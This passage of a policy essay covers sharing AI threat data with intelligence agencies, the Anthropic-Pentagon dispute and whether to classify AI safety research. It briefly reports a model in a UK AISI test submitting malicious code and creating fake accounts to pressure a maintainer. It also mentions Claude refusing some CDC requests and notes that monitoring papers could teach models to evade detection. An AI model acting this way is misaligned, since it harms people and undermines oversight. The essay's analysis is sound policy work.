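The public could lose too, because UK AISI publishes far more than its American counterpart now does. In October, UK AISI published an investigation of its own July test, even though the findings could have hurt its reputation. During the test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

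UK AISI has kept testing the newest American models since the request. On 1 December it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

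OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only in November, and UK AISI tested it with its safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. OpenAI was evidently still cooperating with the British, though the results do not show whether American agencies had the model first. UK AISI also told the public how well the models could hack, what the test cost and what went wrong, without publishing instructions for an attack. The US government has not explained why it could not release similar results from its own tests.

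## Should labs share threat data with intelligence agencies?

When Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in encryption, they revealed nothing about their customers. Data on misuse is harder to share because it comes from private conversations, most of them innocent. Labs already send some of it to police and cyber agencies, usually after a particular threat or attack. An intelligence agency would want a regular supply so its analysts could look for patterns that no single lab has noticed.

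### What agencies could do with the data

Suppose the toxin group splits ten questions among five labs' models, asking each lab's models two. Suppose also that a million innocent chemists use all five labs' models, and that one in a thousand of them asks any given pair of the questions and one in a million asks all ten. Each lab would find about 1,000 innocent chemists who had asked the same pair as the group, too many to investigate. If the labs combined their records and searched for anyone who had asked all ten, they would find the group and about one innocent chemist.

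The combined search works only if someone can tell that the five accounts belong to the same people. Labs could compare payment cards, phone numbers or internet addresses. To avoid exchanging readable lists, they could run each number through a hash function and compare the resulting strings. But there are only about ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer could hash them all and work out which number produced each string. The labs would have to mix in a secret key to prevent that. Even then, the comparison would find no phone or card matches for a careful group that used a different phone and card for each account.

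Agencies can also act on what they learn. A lab can ban an account, but the user can move to a rival's model or download one. The FBI can get a search warrant, the NSA can look for the same people in foreign communications, and diplomats can ask another government to stop a shipment of equipment.

Sharing could also improve the labs' safeguards if agencies share intelligence in return. Hersman argues that companies need threat intelligence to ground theoretical risks in real-world data. If prompts from a lab and a call intercepted by an agency together showed that a group was stuck at purifying its toxin, labs could tighten their filters on purification and loosen them on earlier steps. Innocent chemists would then meet fewer refusals, and the group would get less help with purification.

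### The AI Threat Fusion Center

In July 2026 Hersman proposed a permanent body for these exchanges, called an AI Threat Fusion Center. Its staff would share classified and company data with people entitled to see it, and combine the two in assessments of particular risks. They would test models against classified threats and give labs a regular channel for reporting suspicious behaviour. They would also judge whether releasing certain scientific data would help weapon-makers, and pass on warnings in a crisis.

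She would start with biology, which has no established channel between government and industry. Cyber threats already have several, including the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse.

The centre would accept patterns of suspicious behaviour, dangerous prompts and outputs, findings about what models can do, and evidence that foreigners are targeting a lab or misusing its models. It would refuse identifiable user logs and proprietary information. Firewalls would stop officials from using the data to penalise companies or enforce the law, and the centre would not take part in collecting foreign intelligence. Labs and agencies would govern the centre together.

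Hersman wants nondisclosure agreements and antitrust protections in place before the centre opens. Labs that report in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits and from export-control penalties, though the latter may need an act of Congress. She leaves open which agency would house the centre, and nobody had publicly announced one by early December.

The limits on the centre would remove some of the benefits of sharing. Without identifying data, analysts could not tell that five accounts belonged to one group. And if nobody could use the data for law enforcement, the FBI could not act on what the analysts found. The centre could tell a lab that a pattern matters and let the lab decide whether the case justifies an emergency referral. Alternatively, the rules could include, from the start, a narrow exception for planned mass killings. Either option would be slower than handing over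 names, but a lab or a judge would stand between the analysts and the user.

Firewalls can also weaken over time. Hersman's proposed model for protecting information about Americans is the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from across the US government. In 2012 the Obama administration let the centre keep some records on Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years, instead of 180 days.

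Aviation has a more encouraging example. Since 1976 American pilots have sent confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. Pilots trust the scheme partly because NASA cannot punish them. An AI centre could copy that by being independent of the agencies that regulate, prosecute or spy. However, a lab would be reporting its customers, not volunteering its own mistakes as pilots do.

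### Rival plans

In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose sharing threat data through existing agencies. They want ODNI, which oversees the intelligence agencies, to combine classified threat intelligence with the industry reports and test results that CAISI gathers. ODNI would then warn companies through suitably classified channels. They also propose an exchange in which the major model and cloud companies would detect and disrupt AI agents that hack.

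Their plan could start sooner than a new institution could. ODNI coordinates spying but does not collect intelligence, so it might technically meet Hersman's firewall requirement, though the distinction may not reassure users.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would put CAISI in charge of the government's work on AI risks. The paper predicts that voluntary sharing will prove inadequate as labs have more to lose from openness, so it recommends that officials prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing. It also recommends that the AI industry be represented in a planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Such centres circulate warnings among the companies in an industry, and CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* mentions one for AI as a possible link between labs and national security agencies. But *Prepared,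 Not Paralyzed* was published before the White House removed CAISI's director and reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. Labs might now doubt that CAISI could protect information they gave it.

The Frontier Model Forum already runs an information exchange among labs, under a voluntary agreement its members signed in March 2025. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists what members may share: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats to the models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving tests or profiling attackers.

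| Plan | Who runs it | Are labs obliged to share? |
|---|---|---|
| Hersman | A new centre that labs and agencies govern together | No |
| Rosen and Covino | ODNI, with CAISI | No |
| CNAS | CAISI | Not at first |
| Frontier Model Forum | The labs' own industry body | No |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, and used the exchange to develop guidance on prompts that could serve either research or weapons work. It does not say how many reports were shared or how many attacks were stopped, so outsiders cannot tell how useful the exchange has been.

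It also doesn't cover the toxin group. The forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and a group that only asks a chatbot about equipment is doing neither. The published list of permitted uses does not include telling a government. The forum says it is exploring ways to share with governments and plans to try sharing with labs outside its membership.

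Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans another exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. If several such bodies each hold part of the evidence, someone will still have to combine it.

### Private conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and an agency that regularly received these conversations could search them for much more than weapons. Removing names only partly protects people, because they often mention their jobs, towns and families, which can identify them.

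The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records Anthropic's belief that AI enables forms of surveillance of Americans that existing law did not anticipate. A lab that refuses to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance would contradict that position by sending its users' conversations in bulk to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

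Hersman proposes that labs share only information relevant to a threat. This would protect most users if the labs chose what to share. It would protect them less if analysts could keep asking for a little more context, since each request might be reasonable but the requests together could still yield a full log.

Rules on how agencies may use the data also need careful drafting. The 2015 cyber information-sharing law generally bars officials from using what companies submit to take enforcement action against the companies' lawful activities, much as Hersman's firewall would. But it lets officials use the information to prosecute certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage. Congress had reasons for each exception, but the exceptions make it hard for a user to tell, without a lawyer, what is still protected.

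### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States from unreasonable government searches, and usually requires the government to get a warrant before reading private messages. It does not restrict private companies, but if a company searches on the government's behalf, courts may treat it as the government's agent and exclude the evidence from a trial.

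*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how easily a reporting scheme can cross that line. AOL's software blocked an email because one of its four attached images matched a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email, which nobody there had opened, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearinghouse for such reports. An analyst at the centre opened it and looked at all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that the centre was a government body or at least acted as the government's agent, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL. Ackerman still lost, because the courts found that the authorities had relied on the law in good faith.

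Courts have generally treated companies that scan messages for their own business reasons as private parties. Judges ask whether officials knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help them or had its own reasons. A lab that looks for dangerous users to protect its service and then volunteers what it finds would therefore probably be treated as a private party.

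The risk grows if officials organise the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to drug tests by private railways, even where federal rules allowed the tests but did not require them. The government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it favoured the tests and wanted to share the results. A fusion centre that offered labs legal protection and asked for their findings could look similar. Requiring labs to scan and report would be riskier.

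NNSA's nuclear classifier project suggests a safer design because it kept users' conversations away from the agency. A lab could add to that protection by having its own reviewer read each conversation before sharing it with an intelligence agency. This review could also matter legally, because appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that only a company's software has checked.

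This doctrine matters most when prosecutors need the evidence. An agency that only wants to warn a port or improve a filter may never use the evidence in court. The Fourth Amendment also gives little protection to foreigners outside the United States, who are the main targets of American intelligence.

### Frightened users and foreign customers

Surveillance can discourage people from doing legal things. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of NSA surveillance. A student who wants to understand nerve agents, or a parent whose child has swallowed something poisonous, might similarly avoid asking a chatbot.

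Some of those users would switch to downloadable models, which labs cannot monitor. Dangerous users would have an even stronger reason to switch. Heavy sharing could therefore leave labs with less evidence to share.

Labs could ease fears about reporting by publishing how many users they report, to which agencies and for what broad reasons. That would not reassure everyone, but rumours about a secret arrangement would probably frighten more people than the figures would. Too little reporting can also put users at risk, as the Tumbler Ridge shooting showed.

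Customers abroad are harder to reassure. Snowden's documents showed that the NSA was obtaining foreigners' data from American technology companies. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's highest court struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance. A German drug company deciding whether to put its research into Claude or ChatGPT would have good reason to ask which agencies might see it, and could choose a downloadable model instead if it disliked the answer.

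Hersman would build links with allies' institutions, including UK AISI, and perhaps later with the rest of the Five Eyes. A British body's involvement may reassure British customers, but German companies would have to trust a system in which their own government had no say. A promise to keep business customers' content out of any exchange might reassure them more, although a weapons group could then keep its content out by setting up a company.

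### Antitrust and export controls

Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from colluding, so if five labs agreed to delay their next models because of a shared safety finding, customers or officials could accuse them of limiting competition. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would keep such fears from deterring genuine work on AI security.

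The antitrust problem looks manageable even without the bill. Hersman argues that well-designed sharing can avoid antitrust trouble, citing a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. She would reduce the risk further by pooling anonymised data inside the centre, so that rivals don't see each other's submissions. The Frontier Model Forum's members have also exchanged information for more than a year under rules meant to comply with antitrust law.

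Export controls are a bigger obstacle than antitrust law, especially for biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons. If a lab sends a rival a controlled finding about weapons and one of the rival's foreign employees reads it, the lab may in effect have exported it. Sending the finding only to cleared American officials should carry less risk, but a lab's lawyers will want written confirmation of that. An official safe harbour would help more here than in antitrust.

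### What earlier schemes delivered

A lab could accept all these risks and get nothing back. The closest precedent is Automated Indicator Sharing, a service through which CISA and companies exchange cyber threat indicators. In mid-2018 only six organisations outside the federal government were sending indicators to it, though many more had signed up to receive them. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2020 that the quality of the information had improved little, partly because few participants contributed. Indicators often lacked the context defenders needed to act on them.

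The inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022 and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. Much of the fall came after one federal agency stopped contributing, which shows that a national exchange can depend heavily on one supplier. The fall is therefore not evidence that companies suddenly lost interest, but legal protection from the 2015 law was evidently not enough to make them contribute.

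Banks have the opposite problem. The law requires them to report suspicious transactions and protects them when they do, and financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal 2023. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobbying group, the typical bank heard back from law enforcement on roughly 4% of its reports. GAO found in 2019 that agencies gave banks only irregular feedback.

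Banks' reports can be useful to investigators even when the banks hear nothing back. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72% had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, but the banks seldom learned which reports had helped. A lab in that position could not tell whether it was reporting the right people.

Combining data does not guarantee good analysis either. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American states and cities set up "fusion centers" where police and federal officials shared intelligence on terrorism. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined 610 draft reports from 13 months of the centers' work. Officials had cancelled nearly a third of the drafts, some because they were useless and others because they might breach privacy rules. The subcommittee's staff found no report that had uncovered a terrorist plot.

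Hersman's centre would have advantages over those bodies, since it would cover a narrower subject and employ specialists. Still, these results are a reason to run a trial with a fixed end date. Labs could send data on one subject, such as toxins, for a year and ask the agencies to report which submissions they used and what they learned. An auditor with a security clearance could check the details. If the agencies sent back nothing useful, the labs could stop. CNAS's plan for compulsory sharing would remove that option, and labs afraid of breaking the law might send the government large numbers of weak reports, as banks do.

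### The fear of reprisal

The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies think it will expose them to penalties. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a useful test of whether that fear is reasonable.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War began over a contract. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to comply. He threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

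Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside military work, and the department formally designated it a supply-chain risk in early March. The department had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those restrictions were in force.

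Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The whole official rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had backed away from a claim that Anthropic could access Claude once it was running on national security systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. Its remaining rationale was that officials did not trust a company that had criticised them in the press.

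Anthropic's ordinary cooperation supplied some of the government's material, though nothing in Lin's account suggests that the Pentagon punished the company for sharing threat data. Emails in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon how Claude behaves and where it fails became part of the official record. Government lawyers also repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Given her ruling, a lab's lawyers could sensibly advise their colleagues to tell officials less about how their models fail.

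In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement supporting the Pentagon from the conservative America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to drop Anthropic for work unrelated to the military.

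The conflict also hurt the government. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA lost access to the model in late June. The model was suspended at the time, and a version of the article on the sister site Nextgov linked the loss to the supply-chain dispute, so either may have contributed. Government officials outside the NSA had started both disputes. A decision by the White House or the Secretary of War may end good relations between a lab's staff and the NSA's.

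The courts have not settled the dispute. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2-1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk. Lin's ruling on the other designation was still in effect.

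On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its petition, Anthropic warns that the decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

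The administration is also divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official stood by the blacklist in September after remarks by the Commerce Secretary. Lin noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas while defending the designation in court.

The fear of reprisal is therefore reasonable, though the evidence concerns a lab that refused and criticised the government rather than one that reported a threat. Hersman's firewall would not fully address this fear, because a rule against misusing shared data would not have stopped Hegseth from using his power over military purchasing. Labs would be safer if Congress narrowed that power, or if labs gave their most sensitive findings to a body that could not pass them to the officials who choose suppliers.

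### Which data to share

The case for sharing attack indicators is strong. An internet address that hackers use, or a fingerprint of their malware, reveals little about innocent people and can help thousands of defenders. Indicators also go out of date quickly, so labs should send them to agencies and other companies as soon as they have checked them. Labs could publish most indicators a little later. The main exception is an indicator whose release would warn the hackers while investigators are still watching them.

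Capability findings are also worth sharing, and they need not contain any user's words. If a model can help someone through a difficult step in making a pathogen, cleared biologists should know before the lab releases it. Sharing risks export-control penalties, leaks of trade secrets and officials using the finding to punish the lab. These risks justify legal protection and a short list of readers more than they justify withholding the findings, because a lab working alone may not recognise which of its findings matter most.

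The case for sharing aggregate patterns is moderately strong. A lab could report that questions about purifying a toxin had tripled in a month, without saying who asked them. Analysts could compare the timing of the increase with other intelligence, and the lab would disclose little. But small totals can identify people, especially in small countries, so a lab might withhold any total below ten users. That would also hide a group of three people asking about the toxin. Such reports are better for spotting trends than for finding plotters, and they would suit a one-year trial.

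Identifiable logs are the hardest data to justify sharing. Handing them over in bulk would expose many innocent people, invite constitutional challenges and drive away foreign customers, and the few groups it is meant to find may already be using several names. The case for sharing a single conversation is much stronger if a trained reviewer has read it and found it alarming. If lives are in immediate danger, the lab can share it under the emergency exception. Otherwise, the lab can preserve the account while investigators ask a judge for a warrant.

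## Does classified AI safety research help or hurt?

AI labs and government agencies also produce research on how models could cause harm and how to prevent it. Governments classify some of it, and labs keep much of the rest to themselves. Whether this secrecy makes anyone safer depends on what they are hiding:

- A threat scenario describes how someone might use a model to do harm, such as the steps the hypothetical toxin group could take to replace its missing equipment.
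- A test consists of questions or tasks for a model, along with its results.
- A safety method makes a model behave better or makes it harder to misuse. Training techniques and classifiers are examples.

### How publication helps attackers and defenders

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Some hazards lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Others lie in a general idea, because a capable person can work out the details. Even drawing attention to published facts can be hazardous, because a list of the most promising attack methods saves attackers from searching through countless options. A safety team's ranking of the worst ways to misuse a model would be such a list.

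Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. He did not try to weigh these hazards against the benefits of open knowledge.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a partial method for comparing how much publication helps attackers and defenders. Publication helps attackers who have the skill to use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves or learned it from other attackers. It helps defenders if an effective remedy exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it.

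The effect of publication depends heavily on how well the resulting defence works, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten groups want to carry out an attack. Two already know the crucial step and can use it, three could use it if they learned it from publication, and five lack the skill to use it. Each group that knows the step and has the skill has a 10% chance of success. If researchers say nothing and nobody builds a defence, the expected number of successes is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If they publish, five groups can use the step, and the number rises to 0.5 before any defence. A defence that stops 80% of attacks lowers it to 0.1, half the risk without publication, while one that stops only 20% leaves it at 0.4, double the risk. The two choices are equally safe if the defence stops 60%.

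Publishing a software flaw is often the better choice, because the maker can write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s would have been worse, since knowing how to build a centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

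Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that AI research is riskier to publish than software flaws. AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which no software patch can fix. But Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about models such as GPT-2, and they considered only security, not the other benefits of open science, such as letting outsiders see what labs are doing.

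### Threat scenarios

The case for secrecy is strongest for detailed scenarios. If an agency published the toxin group's likely workaround, another group could try it within days, while most defences would take much longer. Customs officers would have to learn to recognise the substitute device, suppliers would have to check their customers, and hospitals might need an antidote that does not exist. AI labs could adjust their classifiers faster, but a private warning is enough for that.

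Secrecy may have worked in nuclear physics. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding results in 1940 because they feared a German atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but could never obtain enough of it.

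Mark and Scher see nuclear secrecy as a precedent for classifying some AI research. They note that no terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon. But the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium probably did more to prevent that than the secrecy of the research. AI misuse that needs only a laptop and a downloadable model has no such bottleneck, so preventing it would depend more on secrecy.

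The graphite story also shows how secrecy can harm the people who practise it. The German scientists' error survived because nobody who knew better corrected it. An agency that shows its scenarios to very few people shields its own errors from correction in the same way, as American agencies did with Curveball's claims about Iraq. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, said that many insiders owe their power to their access to secrets, so they have a personal reason to see publication as dangerous.

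An agency can reduce this problem without publishing a recipe. It could ask cleared specialists who had no part in writing a scenario to try to refute it. It could also publish general conclusions, for example that most groups struggle to get equipment rather than instructions. That would help lawmakers decide what to regulate without telling the groups anything new.

### Test questions and results

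A test's questions are usually more dangerous than its results. An examiner who tests whether a model can supply a missing step in making a weapon has to know that step, and the question may reveal it. Published questions can also end up in later models' training data. To prevent this, researchers sometimes put a "canary" in a document, a unique string of characters that labs can search for so they can leave the document out of training. This works only if every lab looks for the string, and it does not keep out summaries that other people post without it.

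Secrecy can also hide a faulty test, as the Federation of American Scientists warned about the NSA's hacking benchmark. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the examiners accidentally made eight of them impossible. A model that solves 65% of the other 92 will score 59.8 on average, just below the threshold.

Results are much easier to publish than test questions. Attackers could use a high score to choose a model, but once the model is on sale, they can learn the same thing by trying it. In May 2024, UK AISI reported how five unnamed models did on chemistry and biology questions that it kept private. It has also released Inspect, its software for running tests, which anyone can use with their own questions. CAISI could publish its results in the same way if officials let it resume.

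*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level scale of disclosure based on a similar distinction. Drug companies publish trial protocols, data on side effects and plans for analysing the results without publishing how to synthesise the drug. AI developers could likewise publish the evidence for a safety claim and withhold the dangerous details. Under the proposal, claims that affect whether a model is released would need much more evidence than claims made in exploratory research.

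The comparison with drugs depends on regulators being able to see what a company leaves out of its publications. A classified test needs someone in the same role, such as the outside assessors the Federation of American Scientists proposed.

### Methods for making models safe

Secrecy does the most harm when it covers safety methods. If a government laboratory found a training technique that made models much less likely to deceive people and then classified it, cleared engineers could use it on classified computers, but the models everyone else uses would not change.

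Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning supports publication here. They note in an appendix that if the danger comes from a defect in the technology, the main remedy is to fix the technology. Only a few labs train the most advanced models, and each could adopt a new technique the next time it trained one, so a fix could spread almost as easily as a software patch. A terrorist, meanwhile, gains little from knowing how to make a model more honest.

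Open methods also get more criticism. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) predicts that, by default, only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging the safety of AI that matches the best human experts at every cognitive task. They would be under pressure from managers and officials who wanted to use it. The essay estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

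That range is a guess, but extra reviewers can make a large difference. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 45% with 30 reviewers and 99.8% with 300. Real reviewers are less independent, since people with the same training tend to miss the same things. They also have to read the work to find its flaws. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, cite Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people study it and its developers fix the bugs promptly.

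The AI Futures essay also questions whether secrecy would keep rivals out. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. The essay abandons its author's earlier view that openness would speed up a dangerous race, and now predicts that rivals will race about as hard either way. It proposes telling the public what the newest systems can do and letting outside scientists study them, while keeping the model weights away from terrorists. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, because classifying a safety report would keep it from university researchers but might not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it.

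Some safeguards need secrecy. Computer security experts often cite Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but warn that designers who rely on this get a false sense of security. A cipher can follow Kerckhoffs's rule because all its secrecy lies in the key, which users can change. A classifier has no key, so someone with a copy can keep rewording a dangerous request until it gets through.

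"Defending Against Neural Fake News," which introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news, reported a similar result. After a detector had filtered Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A lab therefore has good reason to keep its classifier private, but it can still publish how it trained the classifier and how often the classifier fails, as Anthropic partly did for its nuclear classifier.

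Other methods make models both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to produce the kinds they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this technique, and it helped make chatbots commercially successful. Some writers on AI safety forums conclude that researchers should share nearly all new ideas about AI only with trusted colleagues. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues more narrowly that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of the riskiest algorithmic secrets. It also notes that labs increasingly keep such insights to themselves for commercial reasons. An official ban on publishing them would therefore change less at the leading labs than it might seem, and would affect universities most.

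Models may learn from the research too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that descriptions of AI can be self-fulfilling, because models trained on them may come to behave as described. A paper explaining how a lab monitors its models could teach a later model how to avoid detection. But labs can filter such papers out of their training data, or add accounts of AI behaving well, without hiding the research from people.

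### Public-key cryptography

British intelligence kept public-key cryptography, a valuable way to protect messages, secret for more than 20 years. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that requirement. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it.

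James Ellis of GCHQ proposed the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in November 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. (NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 system, but Cocks's name is on the internal report about it.) Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 without knowing of the British work. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reported that GCHQ revealed its claim only in December 1997. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

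Cocks's method now protects online banking and shopping. If nobody else had discovered it, the world would have learned of it 24 years after he did. The researchers who published openly also went further. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie and Hellman with introducing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and does not list signatures among the inventions GCHQ claimed.

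This history favours publishing safety methods, and secrecy is more harmful in AI. Diffie and Hellman could work without expensive equipment, but a researcher trying to rediscover a secret method for controlling the most advanced models would need access to such models, which only labs and governments can provide. Independent discovery could therefore take much longer.

GCHQ also had a reason for secrecy that would apply less to AI safety research. Strong public encryption makes spying harder, but an agency loses little if a foreign company's chatbot becomes more honest.

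### The hidden strength of DES

Around 1974, IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), with technical advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, which would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the message with bits of the secret key and puts the result through eight small lookup tables, called S-boxes. Someone who doesn't know the key soon loses track of what happens to a single message. Differential cryptanalysis instead follows the difference between two messages. Write *a* and *b* for two inputs, *k* for the key, and ⊕ for an operation that compares two strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Then:

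(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Because the key cancels out, an attacker can predict how a difference will probably pass through the rounds, have the target encrypt a huge number of message pairs, and deduce parts of the key from a pair that fits the prediction.

The IBM team chose S-boxes that made such predictions unreliable. For any difference going into an S-box, at most a quarter of the possible pairs give the same difference coming out. If a prediction depends on 20 S-boxes that behave independently, it comes true for at most about one pair in a trillion. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later attacked the full cipher this way, they needed the target to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages.

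Coppersmith, who had worked on DES, explained its design in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 but, after discussions with the NSA, decided not to disclose it because it worked against many ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Researchers working in the open rediscovered it between 1988 and 1990.

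So an agency and a company can build a secret defence into a public product and protect people who don't know the defence exists. NNSA's nuclear classifier works on the same principle. But the secrecy had two drawbacks.

Other designers did not know what to defend against. Researchers used similar techniques to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Many outsiders also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES. Coppersmith wrote that the secrecy had concealed strengths, but people without the design criteria could not have known that in 1977. They could judge the key length, which was public. Diffie and Hellman warned that year that the key was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys one after another.

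A lab that accepts a secret government safeguard should expect similar suspicion, and its task may be harder than IBM's. DES stayed the same for decades, so its designers had to get the defence right only once, but labs replace their models every few months, and a safeguard that worked on one may fail on the next. If it does, the people who maintain it need to know why it worked before.

### Reviewing cryptography papers

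As academic cryptography grew in the late 1970s, the NSA worried that researchers would publish methods that helped foreign governments protect their messages. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, and that the agency be able to ask for changes but not demand them.

The system avoided a legal fight and seems to have delayed few papers, but it could not stop a paper that somebody was determined to release. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who worked for Xerox. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

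A similar system for AI safety would be less useful. The NSA probably knew more about cryptography in 1981 than anyone at a university, so its advice was worth having. No agency has a comparable lead in making AI models safe. Reviewers would also have far more papers to read, and would often have to guess how useful a technique would be on models that did not exist yet. Review makes more sense for the few papers that touch on weapons, which the government does know more about. Lab researchers with security clearances already have to submit some of their work for review.

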